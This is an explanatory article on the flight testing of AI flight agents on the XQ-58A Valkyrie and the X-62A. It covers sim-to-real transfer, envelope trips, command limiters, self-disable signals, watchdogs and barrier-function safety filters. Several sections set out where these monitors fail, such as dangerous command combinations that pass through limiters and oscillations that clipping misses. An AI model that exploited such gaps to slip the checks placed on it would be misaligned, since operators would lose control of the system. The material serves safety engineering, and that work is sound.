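| X-62A sorties | Sensitivity to real wind, sensor noise and delay | Mistakes about the Valkyrie's drag, engine or flight computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Wrong units, reversed signs, late or missing messages | Aerodynamic mistakes, because the aircraft's motion is still simulated |
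| Ground tests | Wiring faults, radio interference, errors in the operators' procedures | Anything that depends on air flowing over the wings |
| Valkyrie flight | Combinations of errors that nobody foresaw | Rare failures, which may not occur in a few hours |

Hardware-in-the-loop tests were especially important because two separate programmes had to use the same definition and units for every number. Suppose the agent's developers expressed roll rate in degrees per second and the flight computer used radians per second. The flight computer would interpret a command of 20 as 1,146 degrees per second and reduce it to the maximum allowed roll rate. The agent could still fly perfectly in AFSIM, but the mistake would show up within seconds once the real flight computer was connected to a simulated aircraft.

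The same test can give false reassurance about aerodynamics. If the simulated aircraft uses the flight model from training, the agent will fly it as well as before, even if that model doesn't match the real Valkyrie. A model from Kratos, developed independently of the training simulator, would make a better test. AACO has not said which model it used.

The caption describes the last step before flight only as "ground test operations." An aircraft with wheels can make fast runs along a runway, so its controls start to work in moving air before takeoff. A Valkyrie launched by rocket goes straight from standing still to flying. The remote pilot could at least fly it to a safe height before letting the agent take over.

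### The X-62A flights of December 2022

AFRL reports 12 flights of the X-62A with AI agents at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 1 and 16 December 2022. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy And Changing The Face Of Air Power* (2023) gives their total flight time as more than 17 hours. AACO shared the flights with Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme whose agents practised dogfighting. AACO's agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range, against a simulated adversary. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), they also practised basic aviation and navigation, much the same tasks King later reported for the Valkyrie's July flight.

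Accounts differ on the dates and number of flights. Breaking Defense dates the first two AI flights to 9 December, after a delay from 1 December, so AFRL's dates may describe the period originally planned for testing. The aircraft could fly twice a day, so flying at that rate on the six weekdays from 9 to 16 December would make 12 flights. But Terry Wilson, AACO's manager, told Breaking Defense that by 16 December ACE had flown about eight sorties and AACO roughly six, or about 14 in total. Either his estimates were slightly too high or a couple of flights carried both teams' agents and were counted twice.

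Under either explanation, AACO had flown fewer than ten sorties by the end of December, so it probably flew about four more in the first half of 2023. This is consistent with FlightGlobal's report that X-62A flights were due to resume that year after routine inspections, though none of the accounts describes AACO's later sorties. If those sorties took place, AACO also had more chances to change its agents before July.

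The 12 flights totalled 17 hours, an average of 85 minutes each. That is about as long as a whole F-16 training sortie, so the total may include take-offs, landings and flying between test points as well as time under an agent's control. At the same average, AACO's ten sorties would total about 14 hours.

Few details of the results are public. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the team had no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say what differed or by how much, and he was describing ACE's agents, not AACO's. An AACO official told AFRL that flying the agents was critical to check the difference between simulator and live flight, but did not say what the check found.

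### What an F-16 can prove about a Valkyrie

The X-62A's flights could provide evidence that AACO's software ran on an airborne computer and coped with real wind and real measurements, and that the agents did not depend on one simulator's exact behaviour. Some of this evidence applies to the Valkyrie, because an outer-loop agent commands a motion and relies on the flight computer to produce it. If two aircraft respond similarly to a command for 2 g and 20 degrees a second of roll, the agent has less to relearn.

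Performance is harder to transfer. A fighter with an afterburner can hold its speed in a turn that would slow down a drone with one small turbofan. An agent that has learned to turn hard whenever an opponent approaches could therefore leave a Valkyrie with too little speed, even if its flight computer followed every command. The delays also depend on each aircraft's sensors, computers and control surfaces, and the Valkyrie's delays are not public.

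The X-62A can imitate other aircraft. The pilot switches on software that adjusts the controls so that the aircraft responds like a chosen model. The Test Pilot School had tried this with models of the MQ-20 drone and a Learjet, but AFRL says that the X-62A imitated an F-16 in the December tests. Imitating a Valkyrie would have helped only as far as the model of the Valkyrie was accurate. If the model had underestimated drag, the X-62A would have reproduced that error in flight.

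Having the X-62A imitate an F-16 made the test easier in one respect. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that the school uses a simulated F-16 on the X-62A to remove the differences between one real F-16 and the rest of the fleet. The software pushed the aircraft's response towards a known model. If AACO trained its agents on a similar model, the gap between simulation and flight was smaller in December than it would have been on an ordinary aircraft. The Valkyrie had a flight computer, but no one has reported that it had software to make it fly like the simulator.

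One of the two people on board the F-16 could switch off the agent at any time and return to the normal controls, and software did so automatically if the aircraft broke preset constraints. This let the teams fly agents that might fail, and DARPA even skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which it said saved a year or more. Flights with safety pilots do not show that an agent is safe without them. A pilot in the cockpit can feel an oscillation begin, while the Valkyrie's remote pilot had to rely on instruments and on what the chase pilot told him.

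### Changes between flights

Engineers could respond quickly to differences they found in flight on the X-62A because the parked aircraft also served as its own ground simulator. According to AFRL, AACO's team could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours.

Shield AI, one of the companies in ACE, reports in its case study *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule for how fast to approach at each range, and the engineers added it to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately. It presents this as a lesson about simulation and reality not matching "one-to-one", but the simulated aerodynamics may have been accurate. The reward could instead have failed to penalise an approach that pilots found hard to work with, which a better flight model would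 not have corrected.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that ACE made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. He does not say which software they affected. Retraining a network alters its weights rather than lines of code, so much of the total probably concerned the software around the agents. Either way, the system changed greatly between the first and last flights, so a good early flight was only partial evidence about the later versions. No comparable figure exists for AACO or the Valkyrie.

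### Fitting the simulator and varying it

System identification narrows the gap by making the simulator more accurate. A pilot or computer moves the controls in a known way, and instruments record how the aircraft responds. Engineers then adjust the numbers in the simulator's model until it reproduces the recorded response, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between measured and simulated values.

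*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a model of the X-62A based on this method. The model's developers fitted linear models to flight data, each for a particular flight condition and with its own time delays, and then joined them. The researchers used the combined model to simulate an X-62A controlled by a neural network that commanded throttle, roll rate and load factor, the same commands as on the Valkyrie. A fitted model is most reliable in conditions where the aircraft has already flown, which may not include hard combat manoeuvres. The Valkyrie had been flying since 2019, so recordings of its responses probably existed, but AACO has not said whether it had access to them.

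Domain randomisation leaves the simulator inexact and varies it. Course slides from Stanford (2026) write the simulator as a function of the current state x, the action u and a set of conditions e, such as drag or delay:

next state = f(x, u, e)

Training repeatedly samples new values of the simulator parameters e and searches for the policy with the highest average reward across them. An agent that exploits an error in one version of the simulator will do badly in the others, so training favors policies that don't rely on such errors. The resulting policy is more likely to cope with the real aircraft, provided that the real values of e are close to those used in training.

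Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor (2022), in *Sim-to-real transfer for fixed-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle*, tested both approaches in a wind tunnel. They attached half of a radio-controlled foam aeroplane to the wall so that it could only pitch up and down. Three neural networks, all trained with PPO, moved the elevator to make the pitch angle follow a changing target. The first network trained on a simple linear model, the second on a more accurate model that included friction, and the third on the linear model with randomisation. In each of the third network's simulated runs, the researchers multiplied three aerodynamic coefficients by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and shifted a fourth. All three networks also trained with sensor noise and a varying delay of at least 0.1 seconds.

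In the wind tunnel, the network trained on the simple model performed poorly because of the gap between simulation and reality, while the other two performed well. The researchers then added weights to the aeroplane in one test, doubled the area of the elevator in another and deflected an aileron by 40 degrees in a third. The network trained on the accurate model could not handle these changes, but the one trained on the randomised model still performed well.

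The randomised training did not include friction, yet that network handled it in the tunnel. Randomising some properties can therefore protect against errors in others, at least in this case. The network also had a memory of past measurements and actions, which could help it adapt to the aeroplane it was flying. Wada and colleagues tested only pitch, at wind speeds of 10 to 20 m/s, so the experiment provides little evidence about flight at a jet's speed or with its full range of motion. But like the Valkyrie's agents, the network had to fly an aircraft that differed from its training model in ways its designers had not planned.

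An agent trained with wide variation may fly less sharply than one trained on the correct values. If it must succeed whether the aircraft rolls at 60% or 140% of the expected rate, it has to leave a margin for both. Designers can combine the methods by fitting the model first and then varying it only within the measurements' uncertainty. AACO has not said whether it used either method.

### Missile evasion in randomised simulation

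Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Test Pilot School later tried domain randomisation on the X-62A itself. In a project called Have Remy, they trained agents to dodge simulated surface-to-air missiles. The flights took place in late 2025, according to Defense One (2026).

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in simplified simulations with random variations, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The best agents moved on to more accurate simulators, and at least five flew on the aircraft, in about half a dozen flights. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that "the real-world dynamics are some intersection of all the domain randomizations" used in training.

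Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 test points in the air, which would be about 17 per flight. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, an account of a company briefing, reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g and stayed above a minimum speed without pilot intervention. Aerospace America describes a procedure in which the crew took over after the missile had hit or missed, or when the agent exceeded safety parameters. It does not report how often the agent exceeded them, so "without pilot intervention" may refer only to the evasive manoeuvres.

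The agents usually flew as expected, for example rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Once, an agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed the nose away, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. This surprised the crew, but the agent might have flown the same manoeuvre in simulation, in which case it was not a failure of transfer. To find out, engineers would have to replay the same starting conditions in the simulator and compare the two flight paths.

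Lockheed Martin says it can recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation, and that Have Remy included algorithms to monitor how closely performance in flight matched the simulation. It therefore probably has measurements of the match, but it has published only its conclusion that the tests demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Wang and two other participants in the project told Aerospace America that the method had worked, but the article gives no figures for error in position, speed or load factor.

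Accounts of later tests have the same omission. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight X-62A flights but does not compare them with simulated intercepts. Without that comparison, "robust" transfer could mean that the aircraft stayed within a few metres of its simulated path, or only that it ended up roughly where its engineers wanted.

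## Automatic limits on the agent's commands and flight envelope

Training rewarded the agent for staying within limits but could not guarantee that it would, so the testers at Eglin added other safeguards. Bowers and Thomas describe a "three-pronged" approach, with measures in the aircraft, the autonomy software and the test team's procedures.

| Part | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Envelope trips | Disable the agent when the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit |
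| Aircraft | Command limiters | Clip each of the agent's commands to a minimum and a maximum |
| Autonomy software | Training in simulation | Teach the agent to stay within limits |
| Autonomy software | Redundant envelope trips | Make the agent disable itself when the aircraft exceeds a limit |
| Test procedures | Manual disable | Let the remote pilot switch off the agent at any time |
| Test procedures | Abort limits | Tell the team when it must switch off the agent by hand |
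| Test procedures | Briefing items | Prepare the team for unsafe things the agent might do |

This is very probably the "multi-layer safety framework" that Colonel Hamilton, in the announcement from AFRL, said the July flight had "proved out".

The envelope trips, the command limiters and the agent's self-disable work automatically during flight, so they can respond faster than a remote pilot. In their safety analysis, Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards would be enough. If so, engineers can retrain the agent without proving its safety again from the beginning. The X-62A already worked this way, and an AACO official told AFRL that its safety trips were the key to the team's quick changes between flights.

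### Envelope trips

The host flight computer compares the aircraft's speed V and altitude h with fixed limits, and disables the agent if

V < V_min, V > V_max, h < h_min or h > h_max.

The scripted transition manoeuvre then steadies the aircraft for the remote pilot, whose display shows why the mechanism tripped. Bowers and Thomas mention only speed and altitude limits, but their diagram shows the mechanism also receiving load factor and attitude. It may have had limits on those too, or used them for another purpose.

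The X-62A has a much longer list, with safety trips that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), an analysis of a proposed flight test, gives examples of what such a system may monitor, including the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, sideways slip, roll rate, and how far and how fast each control surface moves.

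Speed and altitude alone can miss a dangerous condition. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the speed at which this happens rises with load factor:

stall speed at n_z = stall speed in level flight × √n_z

Suppose that an aircraft stalls at 60 m/s in level flight and has a minimum-speed trip at 80 m/s. In a 3 g turn it stalls at 104 m/s, well before it reaches the trip. (The XQ-58A's limits and delays are unpublished, so the numbers in this and the following examples are illustrations, not data about the aircraft.)

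A trip also depends on accurate measurements. If the altitude reading is 200 metres too high, the trip acts 200 metres too low. Speed and altitude limits do not keep the aircraft away from other aircraft or inside the test range. Hobbs and colleagues assigned both tasks to a separate monitor in their proposed test, with a safety pilot as backup.

A limit can also trip when there is no danger, perhaps because a gust briefly pushes the measured speed past it. This ends the test point and forces a change of control. Engineers can require the speed to stay past the limit for half a second before the trip acts, but this also delays the response to a real emergency by half a second.

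### Command limiters

A trip takes control away from the agent, while a command limiter leaves the agent in control and changes only the size of its commands. For any command u, the limiter's output is

clip(u) = min(max(u, u_min), u_max)

If the limits on load factor are 0 and 3, a command of 2 passes unchanged, a command of 5 becomes 3, and a command of −1 becomes 0. The roll-rate limiter works the same way. Throttle may not have needed an extra limiter, since it already runs from idle to full. One of Bowers and Thomas's diagrams also labels the limited commands "Nz or roll", with no mention of throttle.

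The minimum and maximum don't have to be constant. The diagrams show the limiters receiving airspeed, altitude and load factor, so they could have lowered the maximum load factor as the aircraft slowed. For the aircraft that stalls at 60 m/s in level flight, the highest load factor available at a speed of V m/s is (V/60)², which is 4 at 120 m/s and 2.25 at 90 m/s. A limiter that kept the load factor somewhat below this value would prevent the stall that the speed trip missed. Bowers and Thomas don't say whether the Valkyrie's limits changed with speed.

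Clipping can also make an agent fly worse. For example, an agent trained in a simulator that allowed 5 g might start a turn that needs 5 g to avoid crossing a boundary. If the command is clipped to 3 g, the aircraft turns too wide and crosses the boundary. Training with the same limiters in the simulator would reduce this problem, because the agent would learn from turns the aircraft can make.

The limiters also depend on the flight computer to produce the commanded motion. A conventional flight computer can fail to do this even when no neural network is involved. On 6 April 2026 the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The elevator movement needed for a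 given load factor depends on both, so a computer with the wrong figures can produce the wrong motion from a reasonable command.

### Safe commands that are unsafe together

Before the first flight, Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters would not stop dangerous combinations of commands that were each within limits. For an aircraft that starts in level flight, the vertical acceleration is initially

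a = g (n_z cos φ − 1)

where φ is the bank angle. In the earlier example of a 60-degree bank held with a load factor of 1, this gives −4.9 m/s², so after five seconds the aircraft is sinking at about 25 m/s and has lost about 61 metres. If nothing changes for another five seconds, the loss grows to roughly 240 metres.

Both commands are well within limits, since the agent can reach that bank at 20 degrees a second and then command zero roll rate. Tighter limits would not solve the problem, because excluding this case by load factor alone would require a minimum of 2, and the aircraft could then no longer fly straight and level.

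Whether a g command is safe depends on the aircraft's bank angle. A 2 g command holds a level turn at a 60-degree bank. At 180 degrees, when the aircraft is upside down, the same command pulls it towards the ground and, together with gravity, gives a downward acceleration of 3 g, so the aircraft loses nearly 60 metres in two seconds.

Combining a roll with a hard pull can also overload the structure. The roll changes how the load is shared between the two wings, so aircraft often have a lower load-factor limit while rolling. Separate limiters for roll rate and load factor would allow both maximums at once. Setting both limits low enough for the combination would prevent this, but the aircraft would then turn less sharply and roll more slowly even when doing only one of them.

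*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) uses simulation to compare a learned system for protecting an aircraft's pitching motion with a classical one. The learned system's advantage was largest in manoeuvres that combine pitch and roll, which is some evidence that combined motions are hard for simple protection systems. The same researchers designed both systems, so a better classical design might have narrowed the difference.

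A limiter could check load factor and bank angle together. Near the altitude floor, for example, it could require n_z cos φ to be at least 0.9, which would raise the minimum load factor to 1.8 at a 60-degree bank. At high altitude, the same rule would prevent the agent from diving, which it may need to do in air combat. The limiter would therefore need to account for height and sink rate, making it far more complicated than a clip function.

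The abstract of Bowers and Thomas's paper, posted by MIT AeroAstro, says that the team created new mitigations for this gap but does not describe them. They may have been procedures, such as stricter rules on when to switch off the agent. The later slides still recommend a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres and say that some problems needed "band-aids" because the system's design was already fixed. They also call solutions based on test procedures "heavy handed", presumably because a procedure that rules out a dangerous combination may also rule out useful manoeuvres.

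### Oscillations that pass through a limiter

The limiters also checked each command without regard to earlier ones, so a growing oscillation could pass through them. Suppose the roll-rate limits are ±60 degrees a second and the agent commands 5, −10, 20 and −40 degrees a second, each for one second. Every command is within the limits, but an aircraft that starts with its wings level goes to a bank of 5 degrees, then −5, 15 and −25.

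If the next two commands are 80 and −160, the limiter cuts them to 60 and −60, and the aircraft swings to 35 degrees and back to −25. Clipping stops the oscillation from growing, but the aircraft can keep swinging through 60 degrees every second. The same pattern in load factor would repeatedly take the structure from its lowest permitted load to its highest.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, describe high-frequency oscillations in control commands as characteristic of deep reinforcement learning. These oscillations can overheat a small drone's motors and cause mechanical failure, according to *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025). They can also waste power. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with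 Reinforcement Learning*, cut a quadrotor's power consumption by almost 80% by training its controller to act more smoothly.

The evidence from quadrotors applies only partly to the Valkyrie. A quadrotor's network often commands the motors directly, while the Valkyrie's agent commanded a motion and the flight computer moved the control surfaces. A jet is also too heavy to follow very rapid changes in command. Slower oscillations, with swings lasting a second or more, are more dangerous because the aircraft has time to follow them. Bowers and Thomas list divergent oscillations as possible but do not report any.

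A simple remedy is to limit how much a command can change from one step to the next:

|u_now − u_previous| ≤ r Δt

Here r is the maximum rate of change and Δt is the time between commands. With r set to 30 degrees a second per second, changing the roll command from 20 to −40 degrees a second takes two seconds instead of happening at once. The limit also delays the aircraft's response to a sudden reversal, and delay can itself cause oscillation. A monitor could instead count large reversals and disable the agent after, for example, four within five seconds. This would not alter normal commands, but it might disable the agent during a legitimate series of sharp turns to evade a missile.

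### The agent's self-disable

The autonomy software had its own envelope trips. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, the software sent the host flight computer a self-disable signal and gave up control. Bowers and Thomas write that the "agent disables itself", but ordinary code beside the neural network almost certainly checked the limits. A check within the network would be a poor backup, since the error that took the aircraft past a limit might also prevent the network from giving up control.

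The second trip helps if the first has a software fault or a wrongly entered limit. But the two trips were not fully independent, because the autonomy software got its information from the host flight computer. If that computer has the wrong altitude, both trips can fail together. A separate altitude sensor for the autonomy software would reduce this risk, but the diagrams do not show one.

The self-disable can also fail if the autonomy software freezes, because the software then cannot send the signal. The host flight computer could guard against this with a watchdog, a commonly used timer that would disable the agent whenever messages stop for a fraction of a second. Bowers and Thomas do not mention one.

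### The cleared envelope

An aircraft can safely fly within a certain range of speeds, altitudes and load factors. For each test, engineers and safety officials usually approve a smaller range, called the cleared envelope. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the smaller envelope on the X-62A leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft after an experiment goes wrong.

The Valkyrie's original trips did not match the cleared envelope, and the testers could not easily change the trips' altitude and airspeed limits. For example, if a test were cleared only above 3,000 metres and the built-in altitude trip were set at 1,000 metres, an agent could descend 2,000 metres below the cleared envelope before the trip acted. Until then, a person would have to notice the descent and switch off the agent.

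According to Bowers and Thomas, fixed limits also meant that the team could not test the trips without "assaulting the real limits". With an adjustable trip, a pilot could temporarily set the floor at 6,000 metres, descend through it and check that the trip worked with thousands of metres to spare. Testing a fixed floor at 1,000 metres would mean descending to that height, leaving much less room to recover if the trip failed. On the ground, engineers can feed the computer a false altitude to check that it switches off the agent, but they cannot measure how much height the aircraft would lose afterwards.

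MIT AeroAstro's abstract concludes that "a new envelope protection mechanism was needed", but doesn't say where the team put it or whether it was ready for the July flight. The mechanism may have been the redundant trips in the autonomy software, where AACO could probably change limits more easily than in an aircraft developed under a separate programme. If so, the cleared envelope was enforced by the same software that ran the agent, and the independent trips in the aircraft protected only the wider envelope. Adjustable trips in the host flight computer would have been safer. Bowers and Thomas recommend flexible limits and involving testers early in a system's design.

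When limits are adjustable, somebody can enter the wrong number or change one copy of a limit and forget another. If somebody raises the safety trip's floor by 1,000 metres but the agent still receives the old floor, the agent may repeatedly set off the trip during normal descents. For their proposed test, Hobbs and colleagues suggested ending a simulated training flight whenever the agent reached a safety trip, so that it would learn the limits used in the air. An agent trained this way might need retraining if the limits changed.

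The Air Force has since tested more flexible limits on the X-62A. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Have Holidays project's April 2026 flights included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users. He does not say how the rules worked or how often they took effect.

### How early a trip must act

The trip altitude has to be set above the lowest permitted altitude, because a descending aircraft keeps losing height after the trip until it levels out. Bill Gray, a safety pilot on the X-62A, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially".

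Suppose an aircraft is diving at an angle γ below the horizon with its wings level. It continues along the same path for a delay of τ seconds, while the computer detects the problem and the aircraft begins to respond. It then pulls up with a constant load factor n_z. At constant speed V, the height it loses is

Δh = V τ sin γ + (V² / g) ln[(n_z − cos γ) / (n_z − 1)]

The first term is the loss during the delay. The second comes from the equation for the pull-up, in which the angle of the dive decreases at a rate of g(n_z − cos γ)/V. Multiplying the time spent at each angle by the sink rate, V sin γ, and adding up the results gives the logarithm. For a shallow dive, a simpler formula treats the pull-up as part of a circle:

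Δh ≈ V τ sin γ + V² (1 − cos γ) / [g (n_z − 1)]

In a 20-degree dive at 200 m/s, with a two-second delay and a 2 g pull-up, the aircraft loses 137 metres during the delay and 239 metres during the pull-up, for a total of 376 metres. The simpler formula gives 383 metres. To keep the aircraft from going below 3,000 metres, the trip has to act at about 3,380 metres, plus an allowance for measurement error.

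The margin is sensitive to the conditions. Each of the other rows below changes one number in the first example.

| Case | Lost during delay | Lost in pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-degree dive, 200 m/s, 2 s delay, 2 g | 137 m | 239 m | 376 m |
| Delay of 3 s | 205 m | 239 m | 444 m |
| Pull-up at 3 g | 137 m | 121 m | 258 m |
| Speed of 250 m/s | 171 m | 373 m | 544 m |
| Dive of 40 degrees | 257 m | 857 m | 1,114 m |

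The actual altitude loss could be larger. The aircraft may speed up in the dive, and the formula assumes that the full load factor is available as soon as the delay ends. If the aircraft is banked or upside down when the trip acts, it must first roll level, which adds to the delay. At 200 m/s in a 20-degree dive, the aircraft loses another 68 metres of altitude for each second of added delay.

A fixed margin has to cover the worst dive the testers expect. To protect a floor of 3,000 metres from the 40-degree dive, the trip would have to act at about 4,110 metres. It would also disable an agent flying level at 4,000 metres, safely a kilometre above the floor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, argue that trips this conservative can keep an autonomous aircraft from doing its job, particularly when the job involves hard manoeuvres close to a limit. A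 computer could instead recalculate the margin many times a second from the current speed and dive angle, which would allow level flight at 4,000 metres but not a steep dive at the same height.

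## Monitors that correct an unsafe command

An envelope trip switches the agent off once the aircraft has crossed a limit. Run-time assurance can act before the aircraft reaches the limit, and some versions leave the agent in control. A separate monitor checks the agent's commands in flight and replaces or corrects any that would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a monitor works the same way whatever produces the commands.

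Hobbs and colleagues count a state as safe only if the aircraft can stay within its limits from then on. The monitor therefore has to do more than check whether the aircraft has already broken a limit. An aircraft 50 metres above its altitude floor and sinking at 60 m/s is still within limits, but very few aircraft could stop descending before they crossed the floor.

### Switching to a trusted backup

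The simplex design pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. In a version that predicts the aircraft's path, the system repeats these steps:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, produces a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a turn into a level circle.
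4. If the backup manoeuvre would stay within all the limits and end in a condition that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, the command goes through.
5. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the backup controller.

Some designs return control to the untrusted controller as soon as the danger has passed. If that controller repeats the same command, the system can switch rapidly between it and the backup. Other designs keep the backup in control until a set condition is met or a person intervenes. The Valkyrie's trips, followed by the scripted transition manoeuvre, resembled this second type, but they used fixed limits instead of a prediction.

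### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Air Force has used a simplex design on F-16s since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It ends the recovery when the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

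In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS started the recovery at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A remote pilot who relied on a chase pilot's radio calls could lose the same few seconds.

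Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, but the higher figures are probably more recent.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

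A hard pull-up makes such late recoveries possible. In the earlier example of a 40-degree dive at 200 m/s, pulling up at 5 g instead of 2 g would cut the height loss from 857 metres to 232 metres, ignoring any delay. An uncrewed aircraft with a lower load-factor limit would have to start its recovery much earlier.

### The Johns Hopkins watchdog

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a similar system, called TACE, for testing autonomy software. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes its "Watchdog", which monitors the aircraft while the autonomy software flies it. Before a test, the test director chooses the limits and the response to each violation. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomy software and commands the autopilot directly.

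For tests at Edwards Air Force Base, engineers put the Watchdog and the autonomy software on separate small computers, so that a fault in the autonomy software could not disable the Watchdog. This is safer than the Valkyrie's redundant trips, which were part of the autonomy software. The Edwards tests used hand-launched Lynx drones in ten scenarios. The Watchdog responded to lost radio links, crossed boundaries, aircraft that came too close together, and violations of the aircraft's limits, such as maximum bank angle. In one scenario, two drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over and they came too close, so the Watchdog sent them to separate holding points.

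Edwards's Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force flew its own first test of the system in February 2019 (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). A Lynx turned back to its safety area as it approached a virtual border. That July, the team moved to a 12-foot jet that could reach about 250 knots (Casem, *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*). The jet test was part of the Skyborg project. Jeff Jessen, the test force's chief engineer, hoped TACE would make it safe to test "air combat-type maneuvers".

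No published account places the Watchdog on the Valkyrie in 2023, and Bowers and Thomas do not include it in their list of safeguards. It would also have been poorly suited to air combat, because an agent that briefly crossed a limit while chasing an opponent would have ended up circling at a holding point.

### The smallest safe correction

An active filter corrects a command instead of switching to another controller. For an agent that commands a load factor n_agent and a roll rate p_agent, the filter finds the values n and p that

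minimise (n − n_agent)² + w (p − p_agent)²

while meeting every safety condition and staying within the command limits. The weight w is needed because the two commands have different units. If the agent's commands already meet the conditions, the minimum is zero and they pass through unchanged. If the agent asks for 1 g when the aircraft needs at least 1.3 g to stay safe, the filter commands 1.3 g, and the agent can continue its manoeuvre.

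A computer can solve this problem many times a second if each safety condition is linear in the commands, meaning that it only multiplies them by numbers and adds the results. The difficult part is finding conditions that keep the aircraft safe in the future as well as now. A control barrier function provides such a condition.

### A barrier function for an altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft is at a height h above its floor and sinking at s metres per second. It can accelerate upwards at a rate of a. Stopping the descent takes s/a seconds, during which the average sink rate is s/2, so the aircraft loses s²/(2a) metres. Subtracting this from the height gives the barrier function:

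b = h − s² / (2a)

At a sink rate of 60 m/s and an upward acceleration of 9.81 m/s², the aircraft needs about 183 metres to level out. If it is 300 metres above the floor, b is 117 metres. When b reaches zero, the aircraft needs its full upward acceleration to stay above the floor. When b is negative, it will drop below the floor even at full acceleration. For a climbing aircraft, b equals h. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, apart from a constant factor, for a vehicle braking in front of an obstacle.

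If the aircraft's actual upward acceleration is u, its height changes at a rate of −s and its sink rate at a rate of −u. The barrier function therefore changes at a rate of

db/dt = −s + s u / a

The filter requires that

db/dt ≥ −c b

where c is a positive constant that the designers choose. The smaller b becomes, the more slowly it may shrink, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Combining the two formulas gives the smallest upward acceleration allowed:

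u ≥ a (1 − c b / s)

High above the floor, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so the agent can dive freely. At b = 0, the condition requires the full acceleration a.

In a shallow dive, the upward acceleration is roughly g (n_z cos φ − 1), where φ is the bank angle. With a equal to g, the condition on the load factor becomes

n_z ≥ (2 − c b / s) / cos φ

Unlike a fixed limit on load factor, this one changes with height, sink rate and bank angle.

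### Correcting a 60-degree bank at 1 g

Simple clipping lets through a command to hold a 60-degree bank with a load factor of 1. If the aircraft is 600 metres above the floor and not yet sinking when the manoeuvre starts, it reaches the floor after about 16 seconds, sinking at 77 m/s.

A filter can prevent this if the aircraft can pull 4 g. At a 60-degree bank, half of the lift acts upwards, so 4 g gives a net upward acceleration of 9.81 m/s², the value assumed in the barrier function. The table shows an illustrative calculation with c = 0.5 per second, in which the agent keeps commanding 1 g and holds the bank.

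| Time | Height above floor | Sink rate | Smallest load factor allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 539 m | 25 m/s | No restriction within the command limits |
| 11 s | 305 m | 54 m/s | 1.0 |
| 13 s | 199 m | 52 m/s | 2.9 |
| 15 s | 106 m | 41 m/s | 3.5 |
| 18 s | 19 m | 17 m/s | 3.7 |

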